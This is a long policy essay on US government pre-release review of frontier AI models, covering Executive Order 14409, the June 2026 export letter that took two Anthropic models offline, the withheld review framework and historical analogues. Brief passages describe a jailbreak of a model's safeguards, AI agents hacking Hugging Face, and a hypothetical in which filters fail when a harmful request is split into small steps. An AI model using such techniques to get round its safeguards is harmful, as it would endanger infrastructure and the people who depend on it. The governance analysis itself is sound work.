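Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, created a voluntary review for the most capable AI models and stated that the review was not a license. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to force two of Anthropic's models offline. OpenAI then held back a new model at officials' request. By mid-September, officials had sent AI companies 28 messages about which customers could have early access to a model.

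### The terms of Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build a "classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of how well a model can hack computers. The agencies also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting the White House and other agencies. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to learn how its model scored.

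The agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer would be able to:

1. ask the government whether a model it is building would be covered;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other "trusted partners";
3. work with officials to select those partners, who would get the model early, partly to protect critical infrastructure from hackers.

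Trump added that nothing in the section authorized "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. He cited no specific statute that would have let him impose one.

The 30-day limit applies before a model goes to trusted partners, not before its public release, as the law professor J. Benton Heath pointed out in Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026). The order doesn't define those partners or limit how long a model can stay with them, and it has no rule for what happens if officials still have concerns on day 30. Under the 2000 encryption rule, an exporter who heard nothing for 30 days could ship. An AI developer can legally release a model on any day, but has no assurance that officials won't intervene afterwards.

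The tests measure only hacking, while the government's 2024 program also covered nuclear, chemical and biological risks. The order's wording would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen.

PBS reported that on the day Trump signed the order, the White House posted, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", and said that such overreach would chill free speech and innovation. The White House was denying only that it would oversee all models, while the order concerned a few of the most powerful ones. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the word "voluntary" but worried about the vague way the NSA's director would choose the models.

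### The letter of June 12

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its two newest models, Mythos 5 and its weaker public version, Fable 5. Lutnick told the company to get a license before it gave either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, "until further notice". He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing that takes this detail from another company's lawsuit.

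Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained. The order was about foreigners, but the shutdown also cut off American customers, whom export law does not restrict.

Lutnick gave no reasons in the letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence, and that the method amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. According to the company, the flaws it found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

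*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes a very different account from David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak that could help make a cyberweapon work, and that officials turned to export law only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had no obvious reason to invent a danger. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions (Freifeld, 2026). Without a published account of the demonstration, outsiders could not tell who was right.

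The two accounts have different implications for drift. If Sacks was right, Anthropic refused a voluntary request and soon received an order, which would teach other developers that refusing is dangerous. If Anthropic was right, officials acted on a weak finding they had barely explained, and a developer could do little to avoid the same treatment.

On either account, a company considering a voluntary review also has to consider that the review may not protect it. Anthropic said it had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and outside testers for weeks before the launch, and that together they had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. That testing gave it no safe harbor of the kind CFIUS gives a cleared investor, and Anthropic lost Fable shortly after release.

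### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, the same kind of private notice that BIS had sent Nvidia about its chips. Commerce usually used such letters to restrict sales to particular buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). This one covered nearly everyone who was not a US citizen or lawful resident.

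The legal provisions Lutnick cited were a poor fit for his order, which required the same license for a civilian in Canada as for an intelligence officer in China. He relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, and on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, he did not explain which military use the models would serve.

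It was also unclear whether the models had been exported at all. Fable's users send questions over the internet and get answers, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's computers. Export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, but BIS has said that potential access alone does not count. It has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

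The government's best reply is that a developer can ask someone else's model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

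Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, offered another theory. He suggested that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might be controlled technology. He found the legal framework plausible on its face, though he wrote this the day before Bloomberg published the letter. But he thought a ban on all foreign use needed proof that Anthropic's filters did not work. He also noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members doubted the existing law went that far.

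Legion LegalTech sued over the directive on June 23. Lutnick withdrew the restrictions a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide.

The order was also issued without the consultation with other departments that an ordinary license application receives. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic controls had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global reported.

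### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, in the dispute over military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth linked that dispute to the export controls, writing after the June 12 letter that each new day confirmed the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar export controls on other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities.

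In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's main designation by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. But HSF Kramer reported in November that a federal court in California had found a parallel designation, made under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

This evidence doesn't prove that Lutnick acted out of hostility, and the warning reportedly came from one of Anthropic's own investors. But a competitor deciding whether to refuse an official's request can take the risk of retaliation into account without proof, as Noah's drug companies did with the FDA. By June the government, already Anthropic's customer and tester, also regulated its exports and judged whether other contractors could safely rely on the company.

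### Trusted partners and a "green light"

On June 26, two weeks after his first letter, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards" were now in place to let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). An annex listed more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, that no longer needed a license for their foreign employees to use the model. Anthropic's foreign employees could use it again too, but Fable 5 stayed offline.

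Besides jailbreaks, officials were concerned about Anthropic giving Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecom company. Lutnick also wrote that Anthropic had promised to cooperate with officials on standards, protocols and releases for its models. His letter did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), so outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had agreed to seek approval for future models.

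OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, but only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had requested the limited release after it showed them the model and its launch plans. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. No official issued an order, and no statute required OpenAI to wait.

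Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30, citing BIS's evaluation of the risk that they would reach the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

| Model | Limit began | Form of the limit | Partners allowed in the meantime | Limit ended | Days |
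|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June 12 | Export letter | None | June 30 | 18 |
| Mythos 5 | June 12 | Export letter | More than 100 US institutions, from June 26 | June 30 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26 | Request | A small group, from June 26 | July 8 | 12 |

A request therefore delayed GPT-5.6 for 12 days, two-thirds as long as a legal order kept Fable offline. That was well within the 30 days that Trump's order envisaged, and OpenAI may have preferred a short delay to a public argument about safety. But OpenAI was waiting under the order's framework before officials had finished writing it.

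### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by its August 1 deadline and then refused to publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On August 4 officials went through the final version with a larger group of companies. Those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, as Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported, but companies that were not invited could not read the framework.

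Public information comes mainly from people briefed on those meetings, cited in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*. The framework covers closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several parts of the administration review the models, and no single office runs the process, so a company that disagrees with one reviewer may not know who can overrule that person.

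The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This protects people who publish their work, much as the State Department's 1980 notice protected academic cryptographers. But the exclusion is odd for a security review, because nobody can recall an open model once it is released, whereas a company can switch off a closed one, as Anthropic did within hours.

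The framework also contains detailed rules for the 30 days of government access. The model must stay in a high-security environment, with logs of everyone who uses it. Employees would have limited access, which Protect Democracy takes to mean the developer's own employees. If that is right, the review could delay a developer much more than the 30-day figure suggests, because its engineers might have to stop improving the model during that time.

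Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This makes technical sense because results from an early version may not hold for the public one, as with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. But it also puts the review just before launch, when a company has already booked computing capacity and announced its plans, and a delay does the most damage.

Many developers of less advanced models will probably fall outside the framework, but Fortune reported that small and open-source labs feared customers would look for government-approved models. Customers could then make the review a practical requirement for companies that the government never intended to cover.

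By October, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was still asking basic questions about the framework, including which models it covered, who had a copy, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

### Thirty records and no text

On August 7, the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four government offices under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework, the names of the companies taking part, and the legal authority for the review. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, answered that it had limited resources and would need more than 20 days. Protect Democracy sued on September 1.

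Its argument began with the wording of Trump's order, which classified the benchmarks but did not say the framework was classified. In August, an unnamed White House official had seemed to accept that the framework was unclassified, telling Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The government had also shown the document to companies, though officials can share classified information with people who hold clearances.

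In September, the White House science office made the first release, 132 pages with almost everything blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). That month, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor. By then OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, and its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The incident strengthened the case both for reviewing powerful models and for knowing how officials reviewed them.

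Protect Democracy and the government reached an agreement in September on a narrower request. But on October 30 the government withheld everything, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. It did provide an index, which describes each withheld record without revealing its contents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a small news site, itemizes the index as follows:

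- **The framework itself:** a seven-page document dated July 31, with the title "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".
- **A draft executive order:** seven pages dated May 24. The government cited this draft as its record of the legal authority for the review.
- **Messages to AI labs:** 28 records, 46 pages in all, dated June 25 to September 17. They are emails and one Commerce Department letter that identify the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release.

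The government now said that releasing the framework could cause "grave damage to national security" and withheld it under exemptions including the one for classified material. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Officials may have classified the document later, or the official may have spoken imprecisely.

The 28 messages are the best evidence so far of how the review works. They began more than five weeks before the framework was finished and averaged one every three days over 12 weeks. The government said it withheld them because the partners came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to the cyber director's office. So it appears that companies sent in customer lists and officials replied with the names they had cleared. A company that has to submit its customers' names and wait for a reply is in much the same position as one applying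 for a license, although Trump's order had described the process as a collaboration.

The index does not identify the models, so it does not show how officials reviewed releases such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4. It also does not show whether officials ever removed a customer from a list, or whether any company gave access to a customer officials had not cleared. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons for withholding the records.

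### Three explanations for a review that is more than voluntary

Critics agree that the review is not really voluntary, but for different reasons. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), Conner argued that no single step created a licensing system but that together they did, because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic and feared the same treatment. He accepted that another administration might also have acted against Mythos, but he objected that a president could use the power in secret, for example by approving one company's model while holding back a rival's.

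On the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the system an involuntary preapproval regime in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). He said that nobody, including the administration, knew its requirements. Officials wrote a framework a month later, so that second claim is now somewhat less accurate. But if the framework leaves "state-of-the-art" and "national security risk" undefined, the people applying it may still be deciding case by case.

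Heath, writing before the June 12 letter, argued that companies would take part because the leading developers could borrow the government's authority, help write the rules and keep smaller rivals away from the best technology. He quoted an OpenAI executive who told Politico that the company wanted mandatory evaluations and did not think any one lab should decide alone. The law firm A&O Shearman was meanwhile advising companies to approach agencies early to be well placed to become trusted partners.

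Conner's explanation fits June best, when Altman did not sound as if he had gained an advantage and Anthropic protested publicly. Heath's explanation fits August better, when three leading labs commented on rules that their smaller competitors could not read. His fear that officials and companies might keep a model among trusted partners indefinitely has not come true for GPT-5.6 or Fable 5, which officials cleared for the public within three weeks. The two explanations are compatible, since a company can resent a review when it causes a delay and still value it when it keeps others out.

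### How far the review has drifted

Firms have waited for government approval that the law does not require. OpenAI waited 12 days for approval of GPT-5.6, and the messages about trusted partners suggest that several labs asked the government to clear their customers through the summer. It is less certain that waiting has become routine, because the public record does not show how many developers released a powerful model without asking.

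The consequences of refusing are harder to classify. Anthropic's penalty was a formal order with a legal basis, though a doubtful one, so its two models did not fall under an informal permit in June. The order mattered more for other companies, because it gave them a way to estimate what refusing might cost. In the earlier example, a company lost $10 million for each day of delay, so a 30-day review cost it $300 million and an 18-day shutdown would have cost $180 million. If the company had known that a shutdown would last 18 days, it would have skipped the review. But Lutnick wrote "until further notice", which set no end date. If the company feared a year-long shutdown, which would cost $3.65 billion, it would wait for the review whenever skipping it raised the risk of that shutdown by more than about 8 percentage points.

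The unpublished criteria are the clearest sign that the review is becoming an informal permit. The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark questions secret, but those reasons do not apply to the definition of a covered model, the names of the offices that decide, or the steps a company should follow, which it has also withheld. Companies that attended the August meeting know more than the public does, so the secrecy most disadvantages developers who were not there.

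A company also has very little to appeal. Trump's order creates no right enforceable in court and provides no way to contest a designation by the NSA's director. Export law gave Anthropic as little room to sue BIS as it had given the chip makers. OpenAI had even less to contest because it had agreed to a request, and outside the free speech cases a court can do little about a request that a company has accepted.

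## Design features that keep a review from becoming a permit

The American review of frontier AI models shows most of the four signs of drift. Several older reviews did too, and some lost them after a reform. The table scores each case before and after its main reform, separated by an arrow, or once where little changed. Where a statute already required a license, the first column counts only waiting that the statute did not require, such as the time software companies spent in talks with the NSA before applying.

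| Review | Firms wait for a yes the law does not require | Refusal has consequences without an order | Criteria unpublished | No decision to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent secrecy orders | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Patent office's SAWS flags (ended 2015) | Yes → No | Yes → No | Yes → No | Yes → No |
| NSA and cryptography papers (voluntary scheme, 1981) | Partly | Partly → No | Yes → Partly | Yes → Partly |
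| Encryption exports (2000) | Yes → No | Yes → No | Partly → No | Yes → No |
| Foreign investment, CFIUS (2007 to 2018) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes → Partly |
| Telecom licenses (2020) | Yes → Partly | Yes → Partly | Yes → Partly | Yes → Partly |
| Satellite imaging (2020) | Yes → No | Partly → No | Yes → No | Partly → No |
| AI chip letters (2026 rule) | Partly → No | No | Yes → Partly | Partly |
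| Voluntary AI testing (2023 to March 2026) | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Frontier AI releases (since June 2026) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |

These scores are judgments, and a reader could reasonably change several of them by one step. The first two columns matter most. The voluntary AI tests gave companies no decision to appeal, which did no harm while a company could ignore the testers and release its model. Foreign investment review has had more procedural reform than almost any other case, including statutory deadlines, a court ruling on fairness and detailed yearly statistics, yet its first two scores have not changed. Buyers in sensitive industries still file voluntarily because the government can force a sale years later.

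Appeals, statistics and deadlines for officials make a permit more accountable. But a review stays optional only if a firm can sensibly go ahead without it, which depends on other features.

### Features that keep a review optional

An agency can publish what it measures, the result that triggers action and the steps that follow, while keeping the test questions secret. A firm can then judge its own product and no longer has to assume the worst about whether it will be stopped. Encryption exporters have judged most of their own products this way since 2010. But published criteria help only if officials keep to them, which they did not do when they sent Nvidia the letter restricting its H20 chip.

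A review deadline helps most when the firm may proceed once it passes. This limits how long the firm must wait, and delay uses up the government's time rather than the firm's. The six-month rule on foreign patent filings worked this way, as did the 30-day encryption rule of 2000. The telecom reform's 120-day deadline can fail because the reviewers largely decide when the 120 days begin. A useful deadline runs from a date the firm controls, such as the day it files.

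People lack the most direct reason to obey a tester that cannot punish them, which probably explains why the NSA's review of cryptography papers stayed voluntary. Formally separating testing from enforcement may not be enough, however. The center that runs voluntary tests of AI models is part of the Commerce Department, which also sent Anthropic the letter of June 12. A government also cannot sensibly bar testers from all reporting of serious dangers. But it can require the enforcing agency to make its own case, under its own statute, instead of treating a poor test result or a refusal to be tested as grounds for a penalty.

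A firm also fears a smaller loss if the law limits how long officials can stop an activity, and on what grounds. In the earlier arithmetic, when any stop was capped at 20 days, a firm lost less by skipping a 30-day review than by going through it. President Reagan's 1985 directive on research limited the grounds, and the satellite rule limits both.

Time limits fit the China Mobile case poorly, because the risks of Chinese government control would not have passed in 20 days or in three years. A limit therefore suits a temporary stop while officials investigate, but a lasting ban needs a separate legal route. No government in these cases has tried a limit of a few weeks, so the feature with the largest calculated effect has the least evidence behind it.

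### Features that make a permit accountable

The reformed telecom review is more open than the old one, but carriers still cannot opt out. Some reviews should be mandatory because the danger is too great to let firms choose whether to take part. The features below make such a permit fairer, but adding them to a voluntary review will not keep it voluntary.

With written reasons, and an unclassified summary where the evidence is secret, a firm can address or dispute the government's objections and better judge its next product. The *Ralls* ruling gives some of this protection to a buyer facing a formal order, but not to one that withdraws after a private warning, so the duty to give reasons has to begin when officials first ask a firm to wait.

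An independent appeal reduces the harm from a mistaken refusal only if it is quick, because a firm whose product will be obsolete in a year gains little from winning after two years. The three appeals by inventors that reached the Secretary of Commerce between 1958 and 1980 all ended without a ruling.

Public statistics do little for a firm whose product is already under review, but they show later applicants how long reviews take and how they end. CFIUS reports withdrawals and conditions as well as formal decisions, so outsiders can see that more deals end privately over security concerns than by public presidential decision. Statistics mislead when they start the clock too late, as the NSA's figures on response times did, or leave out failures, as the FCC's 260-day average did. A fair count starts at first contact and treats a refiled deal as part of the original case.

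Restrictions that expire unless officials renew them shift work from the firm to the government, provided that renewal takes some effort. Under the satellite rule, only a cabinet secretary can ask to extend a special limit beyond three years, and NOAA lifted such limits after about three years. Patent secrecy orders also expire every year, but renewing them does not get harder over time, and thousands remain in force.

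### A censor that must go to court

The nearest legal model for a fair prior review is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to get a license from its Board of Censors for every film except newsreels. According to Middle Tennessee State University's article on the case, Ronald Freedman, a Baltimore theater owner, tested the law in 1962 by showing *Revenge at Daybreak*, a French film about the Irish revolution, without submitting it. The state conceded that the film would have received a license, but its courts still convicted Freedman.

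The justices reversed the conviction unanimously. They accepted that a state might require exhibitors to submit films in advance, but only with three safeguards:

1. The censor has to prove that the law does not protect the film.
2. Within a "specified brief period", the censor must either issue a license or go to court to stop the showing. Any restraint before the court rules can only preserve the existing situation, for the shortest fixed period that sound judicial procedure allows.
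3. The courts must reach a final decision promptly.

Under Maryland's law, the board had no deadline, and an exhibitor who disagreed had to sue. In the one reported case that gave the timing, the first court ruling took four months and final vindication took six. Maryland's highest court had overturned the board in every reported case, but few exhibitors would get that far. Justice Brennan explained that one cinema's stake in a film might be too small to justify a lawsuit, while the distributor could show the film in other states. He had described the Rhode Island book wholesaler's incentives similarly two years earlier. If officials have to go to court instead, they bear the burden of the dispute, and a censor with a weak case has good reason to let the film be shown.

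Brennan cited a New York procedure for obscene books to show that courts could move fast. A judge held a hearing one day after the two sides set out their positions and ruled within two days after it ended. In a 1968 Illinois case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that 50 to 57 days of administrative steps before the censor went to court was too long. The median CFIUS review that reached an investigation in 2025 lasted 91 days, although the Constitution does not hold foreign investment reviews to the standard for film censorship.

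In response to *Freedman*, Maryland rewrote its law to provide a prompt court decision and put the burden of proof on the board, but it still required permits and kept licensing films until 1981. A dissenting justice in a later U.S. Supreme Court case objected that the cost and delay of fighting a refusal still deterred exhibitors. Virginia instead closed its film board in 1968.

Secrecy weakens this model. Brennan relied on an adversary proceeding, in which each side can answer the other's evidence, but a company cannot answer evidence that only the judge may see. And while a judge can assess a film by watching it, a judge deciding whether a technology would help a foreign army will usually have to rely on the same officials who want to stop it.

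In *Twitter, Inc. v. Merrick Garland, et al* (2023), Twitter wanted to publish figures on the national security demands it had received for its users' data. The Ninth Circuit held that the government did not have to follow *Freedman*'s procedure when it restricted information it had given a company confidentially, as part of a legitimate process. It also held that Twitter's outside lawyers had no right to the classified evidence, though Twitter did get unclassified versions of the government's declarations. The ruling could plausibly cover a classified test score that officials share with a developer. It has less bearing on the developer's own product, which the government did not supply.

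The last difficulty is that *Freedman* protects only speech. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that courts would probably protect the algorithms behind an AI model, but not its weights. They support government approval of AI releases and list the safeguards that a licensing scheme for speech would need: clear standards, prompt decisions, court review and a burden on the government. Courts do not require all of these when a rule has nothing to do with the content of speech. Congress could still write them into a statute for chips, mergers or AI models, even if the Constitution does not require them.

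### A century of advice to British editors

Britain's defense notices, now called Defence and Security Media Advisory (DSMA) Notices, are a useful test of whether an advisory system can last. According to the DSMA Committee's *History*, officials from the Admiralty and the War Office met press representatives in August 1912 to agree on how to keep military information from a future enemy. The voluntary system gave way to wartime censorship in 1914 and again in 1939, and returned each time.

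Five standing public notices describe the subjects that worry the government: military operations, weapons, the methods of special forces and intelligence agencies, sensitive sites, and people who work in secret jobs. An editor who is unsure about a story can call the DSMA Committee's secretary at any time. The secretary consults the department concerned and may suggest a change, such as blurring a face. According to the committee's *How the system works*, the notices have no legal standing, editors can reject the advice in whole or in part, and the secretary has no authority to give rulings. Officials cannot issue a notice without the consent of the media members, who outnumber them 17 to four.

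The committee's figures give no sign that editors routinely ask permission. The DSMA Committee (2025) counted 59 requests for advice from April to October 2025, and the DSMA Committee (2026) counted 52 more by the following April. Journalists made 40 of those 111 requests, or fewer than one a week, while officials made 44 and members of the public made 27. Editors also sometimes ignore the advice. In 2017 several British outlets, including the BBC, named the former spy Christopher Steele as the author of a dossier on Donald Trump despite a notice asking them not to.

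The DSMA Committee's *Minutes of a Meeting Held in the Ministry of Defence* (2026) includes the secretary's account of a dispute over a documentary about the 2018 Salisbury poisonings. A government department feared that the film would reveal classified decontamination techniques, but considered the matter too sensitive to discuss even with him. He therefore had no advice to give, and Channel 4 broadcast the film. The footage turned out to have been on the internet for more than eight years. In a permit system, the department's silence could have held up the broadcast indefinitely.

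The DSMA system also shows signs of drifting toward a permit. The DSMA Committee's *Minutes of a Meeting Held in the Ministry of Defence* (2025) mention a book that took far longer to clear than the usual seven-week target. Members accepted that the book raised real security issues, and the committee did not record whether the author had a legal duty to submit it. In another case, a journalist dropped an article about how the agencies had gathered intelligence on two men accused of spying for China. The secretary had asked him only to leave out the methods, but they were its subject.

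Spinwatch, a group that investigates lobbying and propaganda, obtained two notices that the committee had sent to editors in confidence about the poisoning of Sergei Skripal in Salisbury. It called the system a form of state censorship and suspected that the word "advisory" was meant to hide this. The complaint about confidentiality is fair, since readers cannot tell which details editors left out on advice. Editors who consider ignoring the advice also know that the Official Secrets Act still applies.

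The government has to use the courts or the police to stop a story, and the committee plays no part in that. After an official accidentally released the personal details of Afghans who had asked Britain for protection, a journalist accepted the secretary's advice not to publish. The government separately asked a judge for an injunction, and the judge imposed a stricter order that kept its own existence secret. The secretary told the committee that his office had no role in the application. The government had to persuade a judge, much as Maryland's censors did after *Freedman*, but the order's secrecy shows how little the public may learn from such a case.

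Britain's D-notice system came closest to collapse in 1967, when Prime Minister Harold Wilson treated its advice as an order. He accused the *Daily Express* of breaching two notices with an article about the government's interception of private cables. An inquiry found against the government, which rejected the findings, and the committee's secretary resigned. After a review in 2015, the government refused to appoint an independent chair because this might have turned an advisory body into one that arbitrates disputes, according to the DSMA Committee's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The government also had an interest in keeping its own official in the chair. The same concern about arbitration is a reason to be cautious about adding appeals to a voluntary review, because an appeal body needs a ruling to review.

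Advisory systems can fade away too. Australia had similar voluntary notices, but the committee that issued them last met in 1982, according to the National Archives of Australia's *D Notices*. A decade later, newspapers told officials they had not known the system still existed. Britain's system has probably lasted because editors helped write the notices and can usually publish a story the same day after removing a sensitive detail. But Britain's committee concedes that the system has "never been wholly effective", partly because some small publishers have never followed it.

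### Would clocks lead to more refusals?

Officials who run out of time may refuse whatever they have not finished examining, or ask the firm to start again. The secrecy order on Adi Shamir's identification scheme came three days before the six-month limit and looks very much like a hurried refusal. Companies withdrew and refiled about a quarter of their CFIUS notices in 2025.

A review is most likely to become a permit where officials can refuse without any burden on themselves. *Freedman* requires the censor to go to court, and the satellite rule requires a senior official to sign any objection. Congress bars CFIUS from suggesting that companies refile short declarations, and it could extend that ban to full notices. The problem hardly arises in a truly optional review, because officials cannot refuse permission.

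Permission by default creates a different risk, because something dangerous may go ahead unexamined. The patent rule limits the damage because officials can still issue a secrecy order after the six months end. This kind of deadline gives a firm less certainty than a safe harbor, but it is easier for a government to grant.

### Would published criteria help adversaries?

Publishing a threshold helps people who want to stay just below it, as Nvidia did with the H20. Officials can avoid this for a while by keeping the limit secret, but then every honest firm has to guess what it is. If a published limit proves too loose, officials can tighten it for everyone at once.

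The objection that disclosure helps adversaries is much stronger for test questions and intelligence reports than for general criteria. Britain's standing notices reveal that the government wants to protect its encryption capabilities, which foreign spies already knew. Britain revealed more when it released its list of sensitive patent subjects, and outsiders cannot check whether an adversary learned anything useful from it.

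### Is the sample too small?

Ten cases are too few for statistics, and nearly all of them are American. They also became well known largely because somebody complained, sued or held a hearing. Quiet reviews that worked leave little evidence, so the cases cannot show how often reviews drift into permits. Parrillo's interviews suggest that such drift is far from universal. The sample does include some reviews that stayed voluntary or drifted little, such as the NSA's reading of cryptography papers. Without them, we could not tell which features the failed reviews lacked.

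A more serious problem is that officials may have adopted published criteria and automatic deadlines only after they stopped caring about control. Foreign competitors were already selling strong encryption when the government loosened its encryption rules in 2000, and sharp satellite images when it loosened its imaging rules in 2020. CFIUS and the telecom reviewers still had something they badly wanted to protect, and they kept their power to delay or block. If so, the criteria and deadlines did little to cause the government's retreat.

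The patent rule is the best evidence that a government can limit its own reviewers while it still has a great deal to hide. Congress adopted the six-month limit during the Korean War, when secrecy orders were multiplying. The British notices also cover secrets that the government still values highly, though two cases cannot show that governments generally accept such limits.

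## Applying the lessons to classified testing of AI models

AI models resemble the encryption software of the 1990s in that foreign companies also make them, most people use them for harmless work, and officials cannot fully explain their worries about them without revealing secrets. But AI models differ from earlier technologies in ways that affect how a review should work.

Models change quickly. Anthropic replaced its strongest model twice between April and September 2026, so a 120-day review like the one telecom carriers face could have outlasted each version. Treating the government's silence as approval is safer for hosted models, which run on the developer's own computers, because the government can still act after release if testers miss a danger. It can no longer do so once a developer publishes the weights.

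The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. Testers can get to know them all, as the NSA knew the few dozen cryptographers of 1982, but each lab also sees how the government treats the others. The government also buys models from the companies it tests, so a contract dispute can lead to one over safety.

### A 30-day review of one model

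Executive Order 14409 gives officials up to 30 days with a model, but it is "anybody's guess" what happens if they have not finished by then, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The hypothetical regime below includes a rule for unfinished reviews. Its numbers are illustrative, and it would need an act of Congress because it includes a power to stop a release.

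The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would publish a set of practice tasks and a threshold, such as solving half the tasks within ten tries each, with the model's safeguards turned off. Developers would run the tasks themselves and could release a model that fell below the threshold without telling anyone. If a model scored higher, its developer could submit it for classified testing but would face no legal penalty for declining.

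| Day | Developer | Officials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Submits the model with and without its safeguards | The 30 days begin |
| 3 | Supplies anything missing | Last day to point out a gap, using a published checklist |
| 4 to 20 | Keeps improving the model and reports changes | Run the classified tests |
| 21 | Receives the results | Give details to employees with clearances and an unclassified summary to the company |
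| 22 to 29 | Repairs faults | Test the repairs |
| 30 | May release the model | Silence counts as consent |

Officials could stop a model at any time, whether or not the company had submitted it, but only through a written finding signed by a Senate-confirmed official from outside the testing agencies. The finding would name a specific, grave harm and explain why models already on the market did not create the same danger.

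Anthropic has proposed a definition of grave harm in a draft bill it pitched to lawmakers. Under the bill, the government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A law should add nuclear and chemical weapons to that list.

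After signing the finding, the government would have three days to ask a judge to extend the stop, and the judge would have to rule by day 14. Without a ruling, the stop would end after 20 days. Officials could not use export controls or any other power to get around these limits.

### A dangerous model

Suppose the testers find on day 12 that a hosted model can take over the control systems of a common type of water plant despite its filters. On day 21 the developer's cleared staff get the details. The unclassified summary says that the model can attack industrial equipment and that the filters fail when a user splits the request into small steps. The developer can probably fix the filters by day 30, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with the flaws government testers reported in 2025.

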